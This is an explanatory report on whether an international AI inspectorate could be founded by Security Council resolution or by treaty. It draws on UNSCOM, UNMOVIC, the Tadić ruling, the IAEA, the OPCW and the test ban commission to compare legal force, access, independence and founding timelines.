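# Security Council inspection bodies and treaty agencies as foundations for AI oversight

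## Two ways to found an inspection body

International inspection bodies send their own staff into states to check whether those states follow a rule. Most experience with them comes from weapons control. Inspectors have measured uranium at reactors, watched workers destroy nerve gas and searched Iraqi factories for missile parts. Researchers now ask whether a similar body could check how companies and states develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

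Weapons inspectorates have been founded in two main ways. The UN Security Council, a group of fifteen states that can issue binding orders to maintain peace, can create an inspectorate by resolution, as it did for Iraq in 1991. States can also write a treaty that sets up an agency and then join it one by one, which is how the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies began.

Inspectors who want to see which AI model an operator is training at a data centre can get their authority from the Security Council or from a treaty. Inspectors sent by the Council rely on the host state's promise, made when it joined the United Nations, to carry out the Council's decisions. Inspectors from a treaty agency rely on the host state's agreement to this particular kind of inspection. If the host state has made neither commitment, inspectors can only ask for an invitation.

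### What an AI inspector would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. It splits the job of verification in two and covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

Inspectors would check what the operator declares, confirming that a model came from the training run described and that its results on required safety tests are genuine. To do this, they need the logs (records of what the chips ran), the training data, the code and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They would also look for what the operator leaves out, checking that the declared jobs account for all the computing done in known data centres and that nobody keeps a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips.

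Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to gather this evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. These methods also require quite different permissions. A right to enter a building does not include a right to attach a device to its network or to question an engineer whose employer objects, so whoever founds the body has to put each of these rights in writing.

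Companies own much of what the inspectors would want to see. Frontier AI developed as a commercial product, so the firms that sell it also buy the chips, rent or build the data centres and guard the weights as their most valuable secret. Nuclear weapons programmes, by contrast, belonged to governments. International law mostly places duties on states, so a government that accepts AI inspection must also make its companies give inspectors access, usually through domestic law. The companies will fear theft, so Baker and colleagues treat protecting models, data and code as a condition of any workable scheme.

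### The Security Council's powers

The Council's powers come from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization. The important powers for founding an inspection body are in Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose binding measures once it finds a threat to the peace.

Under Article 39, the Security Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It then either makes recommendations or decides on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions, cuts in transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. Inspection is not among these examples, but the list is open because the drafters introduced it with the words "may include". Article 29 separately allows the Council to set up any subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its functions.

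Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can veto a resolution by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it, although the wording might suggest otherwise. In December 1999, the Council voted to replace its Iraq inspectorate by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq*, 1999). Three of the abstainers were permanent members. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that the abstentions left the resolution's legal status intact but would probably weaken it politically.

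Article 27(3) also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, under Chapter VI and one paragraph of Article 52. A permanent member can therefore veto a Chapter VII measure against itself, including an inspection.

Under Article 25, UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. This binds even states that were not on the Council or that spoke against the measure. Article 25 covers only decisions, so a resolution that only recommends inspection gives inspectors no right of entry. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. A state could not, for example, turn Council inspectors away because a trade treaty obliges it to protect a foreign firm's secrets.

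A state also could not easily object that a data centre is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

### How a treaty binds

The rules for the other route, founding a body by treaty, are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. This matters less because customary law binds states whether or not they join a treaty, and LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade-related treaties, describes the convention as a codification of customary law.

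Negotiators first settle a text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule. Governments then sign. For most large treaties, signing does not yet commit a state to the terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. Even then, the treaty does not enter into force until the condition set in its text is met. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

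From that point the parties must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Under Article 34 of the convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. The scholarly commentary *Article 34* derives the rule from the sovereignty and independence of states and acknowledges that it is not absolute. The main exception is custom, since a treaty rule can in time become customary law and so bind states outside the treaty. A new and detailed inspection regime is unlikely to become custom, because custom develops from what states generally do.

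Parties can leave a treaty under its terms or with the agreement of all the other parties. Members of the IAEA have been able to withdraw at any time by written notice since 1962, when the Statute's first five years ended.

A state can join an agency without consenting to inspections. Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards (checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use) to projects it assists and otherwise at the request of the states concerned.

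The UN Charter is a treaty, so an inspection body created by the Security Council also rests on consent. States joining a treaty agency accept rules they have already read, whereas UN members agreed in advance to accept Council decisions without knowing what they would be.

### The bodies in the comparison

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was the Security Council's first inspectorate for Iraq. The Council created it after the war over Kuwait, in *Resolution 687 (1991)* of 3 April 1991, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It assigned the nuclear work to the Director General of the IAEA. Inspections ran until late 1998.

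In Resolution 1284 of December 1999, the UN Security Council established the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) "as a subsidiary body of the Council" to replace UNSCOM and take over its responsibilities. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for about four months before the invasion of 2003, and the Council closed the commission in 2007.

The Council also created the Resolution 1540 Committee, which has no inspectorate. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, reviews states' reports on those laws.

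The IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and 81 nations approved its Statute in October 1956, according to the IAEA's *History*. A Board of Governors drawn from the member states runs the agency between annual conferences of all members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to verify compliance. In a lecture to trainee inspectors, *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (2000), Hans Blix, who led the IAEA and later UNMOVIC, noted that the convention is unusual because the five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, accept the same ban on possession as everyone else.

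The IAEA predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although people often write that the treaty created it. The IAEA's Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, as the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016) records, and the NPT dates from 1968. When diplomats negotiated the Statute, only three states had nuclear weapons and "nonproliferation" was not yet a policy term, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*.

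The NPT gave an existing agency much more to do. Under Article III.1, which Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* quotes, each party without nuclear weapons undertakes to accept safeguards under an agreement it negotiates with the IAEA. The preamble to Iran's agreement cites the NPT for Iran's duty to accept safeguards and the IAEA's Statute for the agency's power to conclude the agreement. An AI agency could grow in the same way, with one treaty to found it and a later one to oblige states to admit its inspectors.

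### Four meanings of authority

Claims that one foundation gives inspectors more "authority" than the other tend to conflate four separate things. The rest of the comparison covers all four for each body.

Legal bindingness covers which states must admit the inspectors and how a state can end that obligation. The Security Council can bind every UN member with a single vote, provided no permanent member vetoes it. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, until they withdraw.

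Physical access means that inspectors actually reach the machine, the file or the engineer. Iraq was under about as strong a legal duty to grant access as international law can impose, and the Council had prescribed that it be immediate, unconditional and unrestricted. Yet Iraq "at all times, had the full executive power", as Blix put it. Its officials could delay or refuse entry at any site, and the unarmed inspectors could only complain to New York. Inspectors who enter with a state's consent can still miss what matters. Under the early nuclear safeguards, they went mainly to points that the state and the IAEA had agreed for each declared installation, and they missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme until the inspections of 1991. An AI inspectorate could fail in both ways, because guards could keep it out or the state could show it only data centres that are not the ones of concern.

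An inspection body is independent of its founder if the states behind it cannot dictate whom it hires, where it looks or what it reports. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM for most of its life, explains in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that the Council wanted its own body to make the most sensitive choices, such as which undeclared sites in Iraq to search. UNSCOM was close to its founder by design, and Ekéus credits much of its success to the support of a united Council. The IAEA is more independent. Its staff may not take instructions from outside the agency, and its Board decides most questions by simple majority, with no veto. Its members still have some power over it, because the Board controls the Director General and the outgoing Board reserves seats on the next Board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

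How long an inspection body survives depends on what happens when its founders fall out or lose interest. By Ekéus's account, UNSCOM ended after the Security Council was no longer united in supporting it. A treaty agency can continue after losing members. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The IAEA still operates under its 1956 Statute, and it later took on the verification of a treaty that its founders had not imagined.

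## Whether the Council may create such a body: the Tadić ruling and the war crimes tribunals

Chapter VII mentions neither inspectorates nor criminal courts, yet the Security Council has created both. In 1993 it founded the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) by resolution. The first person to stand trial there, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. His lawyers said that states should have founded it by treaty or amended the UN Charter first. A government that wanted to keep out AI inspectors sent by the Council could make much the same argument.

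To save time, the Council had created the first tribunal without a treaty. *A New Nuremberg?* (Alvarez, 1997) describes a fear that negotiations would take so long that the evidence would disappear, leaving no hope of convictions. The Council gave the same reason for creating a second tribunal, for Rwanda, in 1994.

### Whether the judges could hear the objection

Three ICTY trial judges were the first to consider Tadić's challenge. In the *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (August 1995), they declined to rule on whether the Council had acted lawfully. They said that their criminal court, with its narrow remit, had no authority to review the body that had set it up, and that whether Yugoslavia presented an emergency was a political question for the Council alone. They added, however, that the Council had plainly not acted arbitrarily.

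Tadić appealed, and the five judges of the Appeals Chamber decided by four votes to one that they could examine whether the Council had founded the tribunal lawfully. The ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), issued on 2 October, starts from the principle that a court has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, which lawyers call *compétence de la compétence*. If the Council had founded the tribunal unlawfully, the tribunal had no legitimate power over anyone, so the judges had to settle that point first. A clause in the tribunal's statute might have taken away their power to determine jurisdiction, but the statute had no such clause.

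The judges considered the legality of the Council's resolution only as far as they needed to decide whether they could try Tadić, and did not claim a general right to review the Council. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had done something similar in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. It said it had no power of judicial review over UN organs, but still considered the objections to their resolutions.

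This principle applies to judges, not inspectors, so it would not let an AI inspectorate rule on whether its own mandate was lawful. A state or company that thought the mandate unlawful would have to raise the point in a case that a court already had the power to decide.

### How the judges read the Charter

Article 39 sets the condition for using Chapter VII. The ICTY judges held that it gives the Council very wide discretion, but that the Council is not "unbound by law" and must stay within the purposes and principles of the United Nations. They described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than aggression, which a court can test more easily against legal criteria.

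The judges did not work out where the limits of the Council's power lie, because the case did not require it. A war was already under way in Yugoslavia when the Council acted. Even a purely internal war would have counted as a threat to the peace, since the Council had treated civil conflicts in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as such threats and UN members had generally accepted this. Tadić had also dropped this part of his challenge by the time of the appeal.

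Tadić still contested the choice of measure. His lawyers pointed out that none of the examples in Article 41 is judicial and that states carry out all of them. The judges answered that the examples are illustrative. The article requires only that a measure not involve armed force, and it does not say that states must carry the measure out. The judges reasoned that if the United Nations can order a measure that its members then carry out, it can all the more readily carry one out through its own organs when it has the resources.

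Tadić next argued that the Council has no judicial powers and so could not give any to a tribunal. In the judges' view, the Council had created the court as a tool for its own job of keeping the peace, rather than delegating one of its functions. They compared this to the General Assembly, which has no military or judicial powers but had set up a peacekeeping force for the Middle East in 1956 and a tribunal for disputes with UN staff. The ICJ had upheld the staff tribunal in 1954 on the ground that the Assembly was using its power to regulate staff relations.

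The defence also said that the tribunal had done nothing to bring peace. The judges replied that a measure's legality cannot depend on whether it later succeeds.

Finally, Tadić relied on the human right to be tried by a court "established by law". The judges considered three meanings of the phrase:

- **A legislature created the court.** This could not apply, because the United Nations has no parliament.
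- **A body with a limited power to make binding decisions created it.** The Council is such a body when it acts under Chapter VII.
- **The court conforms to the rule of law.** A competent organ must have set it up by the proper procedure, and it must guarantee a fair trial.

They found the last meaning the most sensible and held that the tribunal met it, since its statute repeated the fair-trial guarantees of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights almost word for word. This right protects people who face a criminal charge, so it would matter to an AI body only if the Council let that body punish people as well as inspect data centres.

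### The objection that the tribunal judged itself

As expected, all five appeal judges rejected Tadić's challenge to the tribunal's creation. Alvarez remarks in *The Likely Legacies of Tadic* that a cynic would say the judges "had little choice" but to uphold an enterprise of which they were such an important part. He also expected permanent members to dislike the court's claim that it could examine Council decisions, and states that wanted a check on the Council to be displeased that the court had approved everything the Council did.

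Judge Haopei Li cast the only vote against examining whether the Council could create the tribunal. In a separate opinion (ICTY, 1995), he called the review "ultra vires and unlawful", meaning beyond the tribunal's powers. He thought judges trained only in law knew too little about international politics to second-guess the Council on threats to the peace.

The majority replied that international law has no integrated system of courts to which they could have sent the question, so each tribunal has to check its own competence. Alvarez has doubts about the reasoning but thinks the majority were wise to answer, because a man's freedom depended on it. Swart (2011), in *Tadic Revisited*, accepts that the Appeals Chamber formally settled the matter but finds its reasoning not persuasive enough. Swart also considers a different defence, that a court with a doubtful start can earn legitimacy later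 through fair proceedings.

The judges' interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their arguments, but it does not make the arguments wrong. Their reading of Article 41 is convincing because the article's wording is open-ended. The ruling contains much less reasoning on Article 39, since a war was in progress and the defendant had conceded the point. That limits its value as support for an AI resolution, which would be most open to challenge under Article 39.

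### Orders the tribunal could give and could not enforce

The tribunal had no police. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, a judge issued subpoenas (orders backed by a penalty) to Croatia and its defence minister to obtain documents from the state. The Appeals Chamber unanimously quashed both in October 1997, but the ICTY's *Subpoena issue* (1997) says the prosecutor remained free to seek "a binding order to Croatia alone".

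States had a legal duty to obey the ICTY's binding orders, but the tribunal could not penalize them for refusing. The judges derived this duty from Article 29 of the tribunal's statute. Because the Council had adopted the statute under Chapter VII, the duty applied to every UN member, including states with no part in the war. If a state refused, the tribunal could make a formal finding and report it to the Council, but it could not recommend what the Council should do. By the time of the ruling, the tribunal's president had reported five such failures, and the Council had normally responded with a statement addressed to the state or entity concerned.

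The judges also limited what an order could demand. A request for documents had to identify specific documents instead of broad categories, explain why they were relevant, avoid being unduly onerous and allow enough time to comply. Prosecutors can often work within these limits because they are investigating a known event. AI inspectors looking for an undeclared training run would not know which logs to name, so a resolution creating their body would need to give them a broader right to demand documents than the tribunal had.

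The tribunal could not give orders to state officials acting in their official capacity, since each state decides which of its people will carry out an international duty. But it could summon private individuals directly and compel them to produce documents. The judges based this power on the purpose of the statute and on its express provisions for questioning witnesses and collecting evidence on site. This part of the ruling is a useful precedent because company employees hold much of the evidence about frontier AI. The Council could probably give AI inspectors a similar power to question engineers if it wrote the power into their mandate. The state where the engineers live would still be responsible for enforcing it.

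Croatia's ambassador to the Netherlands told the Croatian news agency Hina that the ruling barring states from citing national security to withhold documents was "a very sensitive issue". A similar ruling on AI inspections would be at least as sensitive for a government whose armed forces use the model being inspected.

The tribunal eventually accounted for all 161 people it indicted for war crimes. The last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, was arrested in Serbia in July 2011, eighteen years after the Council founded the court. The legal duty to cooperate was only part of the reason. NATO-led troops made some of the arrests in Bosnia. The European Union tied membership talks, and the United States tied aid, to cooperation by Serbia and Croatia.

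### The International Criminal Court as the treaty alternative

The International Criminal Court (ICC) does similar work to the war crimes tribunals, but it was created by treaty, which Tadić's lawyers said was the proper way to set up such a court. States adopted the treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998. About 125 have joined, but China, Russia and the United States have not.

Only members have a general duty to cooperate with the ICC. The main exception is when the Security Council refers a situation to the court and orders a non-member to cooperate, as it did with Sudan over Darfur in 2005. Even members may refuse to hand over evidence that relates to their national security under Article 93(4) of the Rome Statute, subject to a procedure for seeking a compromise. States negotiating an AI treaty would probably insist on a similar clause, and a government could easily invoke it to protect model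 weights.

States can also leave the ICC. Withdrawal takes effect a year after they give notice and does not cancel duties that arose before then. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, and that September Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced they were leaving with immediate effect, which the Rome Statute does not allow. States could not withdraw in this way from the duty to cooperate with the ICTY, because it came with UN membership.

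Leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not always put a state's former leaders beyond the court's reach. Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague over killings that prosecutors say took place while the Philippines was still a member. They could do so because a new government had fallen out with him. Mongolia, an ICC member, had a duty to arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, under an ICC warrant when he visited in September 2024, but it let him go home.

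Powerful non-members can put pressure on the court's staff. In February 2025 US President Donald Trump ordered sanctions in response to ICC investigations concerning American and Israeli nationals. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight judges. The sanctions do not change the court's legal powers, but they freeze any assets the listed people hold in the United States and bar Americans from providing them services, which can cut them off from banks and software companies. An AI treaty agency would face the same pressure, perhaps more of it, since its inspectors would probably need American chips, cloud services and technical staff.

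The Council cannot close the ICC as it could the ICTY, though it can ask the ICC to defer a case for a year at a time. Tadić's lawyers had raised the possibility that the Council might abolish the tribunal mid-trial for political reasons, and the ICTY trial judges replied that this would "no doubt" be within the Council's power, just as national legislatures can abolish courts. Alvarez asks whether the Council could also have told the tribunal to leave prominent Serbs alone for the sake of a peace deal, which the Tadić ruling did not settle. In the end, the Council wound its tribunals down gradually. The Rwanda tribunal closed at the end of 2015 and the ICTY two years later, and a smaller body that the Council had created took over their remaining work.

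### Can a general danger be a threat to the peace?

Tadić's case concerned a war in a particular place, whereas the danger that would justify AI inspection is more general, and much of it lies in the future. The Council has made findings about general dangers before, and *Untied Nations?* (Chesterman, 2025) describes how flexibly the Council came to interpret the threshold during the 1990s.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace and placed duties on every state. In 2004 it did the same for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in Resolution 1540. Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for AI, because the Council acted against what people might do with a technology, without naming a guilty state or waiting for an attack. In 2014 the Council found in Resolution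 2177 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Because a virus has no hostile intent, this finding would help with a different AI risk, that a system causes harm nobody planned. But Resolution 2177 imposed no binding measures and only called on states to send help and lift travel restrictions.

Rivalry among the permanent members has blocked or weakened other attempts. The Council needed more than three months to adopt a resolution on COVID-19 in 2020, largely because China and the United States disagreed over mentioning the World Health Organization. In it, the Council described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, wording from Chapter VI that falls short of a finding under Article 39. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have treated climate change as a security issue.

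The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study of the Council, calls the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 "underdeveloped". The Council has debated AI repeatedly, and held an informal dialogue on AI's uses in conflict prevention as recently as 2 September 2026. Yet it has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks, and with its existing methods it struggles to establish who is responsible when private companies and opaque systems are involved. The study recommends that the Council clarify how AI relates to Article 39 and adapt the bodies it already has. A new subsidiary body would need a level of agreement among the permanent members that "does not currently exist".

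The NYU Center on International Cooperation is mainly concerned with AI in conflict, such as automated targeting, disinformation and cyberattacks. Inspecting the development of advanced models would go further, because the Council would have to find a threat to the peace in companies' peacetime commercial work. Resolution 1540 dealt with weapons that treaties had already defined, whereas no treaty defines a dangerous AI model. A finding that AI as such threatens the peace would be too broad, since it would cover even spam filters. The Council would have a stronger case if it named a capability, such as helping non-experts make a biological weapon, or responded to a specific incident.

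A court would probably not strike down such a finding. The Tadić judges left the Council wide discretion, and the terrorism and proliferation resolutions show that it does not have to wait for a war. Getting the permanent members to agree on the wording would be harder than defending the finding legally.

### How far the ruling carries

Once the Council has found a threat, the ruling strongly supports creating an inspectorate in response. Inspection involves no armed force, and it intrudes less on individuals than a court that can imprison them. The Council does not need its own technical expertise, for the same reason that it did not need judicial powers to create a tribunal. It could choose inspection over sanctions, and that choice would remain lawful even if inspectors later missed something.

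The precedent is weaker for a permanent body that inspects every state. The ICTY dealt with one region and with crimes committed since 1991. Its trial judges were also reassured that the Council had only provided for prosecuting violations that were "beyond any doubt part of customary law", and had not established "some eccentric and novel code of conduct". Mandatory safety tests or limits on training runs would be new rules with no basis in customary law. The Council could reduce this problem by having inspectors verify rules that states had already accepted elsewhere, but it would then depend on the slow negotiations that a resolution was meant to avoid.

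The ruling does not oblige the Council to act. Tadić had complained that the Council created a tribunal for Yugoslavia and none for comparable wars, but the argument failed. A state that feared another country's AI programme could not go to court to demand that the Council send inspectors.

The ruling also leaves the veto in place. The judges explained what the Council may do once it has adopted a resolution, but a permanent member can still stop it from adopting one. In July 2015, a year after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to create a criminal tribunal for those responsible, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

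## How long it takes to found a body by resolution and by treaty

If no permanent member objects, the Security Council can found a body quickly, because its resolutions take effect on adoption. It set the ceasefire terms for Iraq on 3 April 1991, and nuclear inspectors started work there on 15 May. A treaty can take decades. Talks on chemical weapons began in Geneva in 1968, and the first inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention took place in June 1997. But Council bodies can also be slow to start work, as when UNMOVIC waited almost three years to get its inspectors into Iraq.

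The table gives four dates for each body. The Iraq dates come mainly from UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) and a United Nations chronology, and most of the chemical weapons dates come from an OPCW fact sheet (2020). The nuclear test ban dates come mainly from the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the commission in Vienna that is preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The start of a negotiation is partly a matter of judgement, so the table uses the date when states began work on a text or set up a group to prepare one.

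| Body or treaty | Negotiation starts | Adoption | Legal force | First inspection or case | Time from adoption to first inspection or case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | March 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 15 May 1991 (nuclear, by the IAEA); 9 June 1991 (chemical, by UNSCOM) | 6 weeks; almost 10 weeks |
| UNMOVIC | January 1999 | 17 December 1999 | 17 December 1999 | 27 November 2002 | 2 years 11 months |
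| Yugoslavia tribunal | February 1993 | 25 May 1993 | 25 May 1993 | November 1994 (first indictment) | 17 months |
| IAEA Statute | 1954 | October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 1962 | About 6 years |
| NPT | 1965 | June 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1972, under the model agreement below | About 4 years |
| Model safeguards agreement for the NPT | June 1970 | April 1971 | February 1972 (Finland, the first state) | 1972 | About 1 year |
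| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997 | 4 years 9 months |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | January 1994 | 10 September 1996 | Not in force | None | More than 30 years so far |
| International Criminal Court | 1995 | 17 July 1998 | 1 July 2002 | July 2005 (first arrest warrants) | 7 years |

### Agreeing on a text

Only fifteen states negotiate a Council resolution, and they need not all agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention came out of the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that then had about forty members and decided by consensus. Some members wanted to link the ban to nuclear disarmament, and others wanted guarantees of free trade in chemicals. Many worried about how intrusive challenge inspections would be. Until late in the talks, the United States insisted on a right to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack.

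The number of negotiators explains only part of the delay. From 1984 the Geneva delegates updated a draft every year, and it advanced when political conditions improved. The OPCW credits the later progress to better relations between the superpowers, the 1988 gas attack on the Iraqi town of Halabja, publicity about chemical weapons during the Gulf War, and a US–Soviet deal to destroy most of their stockpiles. Diplomats who want an AI treaty could likewise draft inspection rules before their governments are ready to sign.

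The need for consensus also stopped the test ban treaty in Geneva. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*) because India had blocked the text. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a month later, but the treaty still could not enter into force without India.

### Ratification and entry into force

In January 1993, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention within three days. The convention needed 65 ratifications, and Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996. Another 180 days had to pass before the convention took effect. In *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kisselev, writing as a Russian diplomat in The Hague, blames part of the delay on competition for governments' attention from the test ban, the extension of the NPT, landmines and NATO's expansion, which all came up in the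 same years.

Hungary's ratification also gave the remaining governments a deadline to join as founding members. The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force, so the United States joined in time. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, missed the deadline and attended the first conference as an observer.

The convention could enter into force with any 65 states. Other treaties name particular states in their conditions:

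- The IAEA Statute needed only three of the five nuclear states it listed, so none of them could hold it up alone.
- The NPT needed the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus forty others.
- The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed any sixty states.
- The test ban treaty needs all 44 states in its Annex 2, which had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated it.

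By the end of August 2026 the test ban treaty had 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Under the chemical convention's condition, it would have entered into force long ago, but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Moscow's stated reason was that the United States had never ratified. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

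Negotiators require named states to ratify because a test ban without the states able to build a bomb would restrain only those that had little to test. But this gives each named state something like a veto, which it can use by doing nothing. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided that problem. States adopted it in 2017 and it entered into force in 2021. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) puts its membership at 75, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

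An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to ratify could stall as the test ban did. One that required neither could start quickly but might have no right to inspect most of the leading developers. The IAEA's "three out of five" formula works best when several states are of similar importance. In AI only two are far ahead, and the formula might bring in neither.

### Why the second Iraq inspectorate waited

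UNSCOM started so quickly mainly because Iraq had just lost a war. The resolution that created it also set the terms of the ceasefire, and Iraq accepted them within three days. By 14 May an agreement between the United Nations and Iraq was in force, giving inspectors the right to enter any location without notice, copy records and take samples.

When the Security Council created UNMOVIC by resolution in December 1999, it had no recent military victory to back its demands. Although the resolution legally bound Iraq from the start, Iraq refused to admit the inspectors until late 2002, under threat of invasion.

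While UNMOVIC waited for Iraq to let it in, it trained inspectors and built a reserve list of people from more than fifty countries. It could then send teams quickly when Iraq did so, and by the end of February 2003 it had more than 200 staff in the country.

UNSCOM had no such preparation. Its headquarters had at most a dozen officers and experts in the first months. Governments lent it inspectors, who usually trained for a few days to a week before entering Iraq. No international body had ever inspected for biological weapons or missiles, so the first teams worked out procedures as they went. UNSCOM also lacked a secure budget. The Council made Iraq liable for the costs, but Iraq declined to sell oil to pay them, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman warned that it would have to start closing its Iraq operations in January unless it received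 oil money.

UNSCOM's speed also depended on years of slower work on treaties. It recruited many inspectors from among the experts advising the chemical weapons talks in Geneva, and it drew on practice inspections that governments had run to prepare for that treaty. The IAEA brought two decades of experience with NPT safeguards. UNMOVIC later concluded that institutional knowledge and technical equipment "cannot be acquired instantly". If the Council created an AI inspectorate now, the inspectorate would have far fewer experienced people to recruit, since nobody has yet inspected a data centre under an international agreement on AI.

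The Yugoslavia tribunal had a similar delay between its legal founding and the start of its work. It had existed for more than a year when its first working prosecutor, Richard Goldstone, took office in August 1994. Its first trial, of Tadić, opened in May 1996.

### Ways to speed up a treaty

States can apply a treaty, or only a part of it such as the inspection rules, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this *provisional application* if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it another way. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally after depositing its accession on 14 September 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria.

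A government can end its provisional application of a treaty simply by notifying the other states that it does not intend to join, unless the states have agreed otherwise. Iran began provisional application of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Some constitutions require parliament's approval before a government can apply a treaty provisionally, so provisional application saves much less time in those countries.

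A preparatory commission is more reliable, though it cannot do as much. The states that sign a treaty set one up to build the agency while ratification continues. The chemical weapons commission first met in February 1993 and over four years set up a laboratory and an equipment store, designed inspector training, recruited trainees and drafted the rules on confidentiality. Leklem reports in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* that the new agency's members approved more than 70 decisions at their first conference, most of which the commission had already taken. At the time, 138 inspectors were on the payroll.

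The first OPCW inspections began about five weeks after the convention entered into force, while UNSCOM needed almost ten weeks from its founding resolution to its first inspection. A treaty agency can start as quickly as a Council-created body once its treaty is in force, if somebody has paid for the preparation. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission left some disputes unsettled. Russia still objected to the cost of inspecting old and abandoned weapons, and Cuba and Iran had questions about the inspectors' equipment.

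A treaty body can do much of its preparation before the treaty is in force, as the test ban's commission has done. Its secretariat started work in March 1997. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 monitoring stations that the treaty calls for, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. China, Russia and the United States all host stations. Russia has revoked its ratification, but it still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna, the commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

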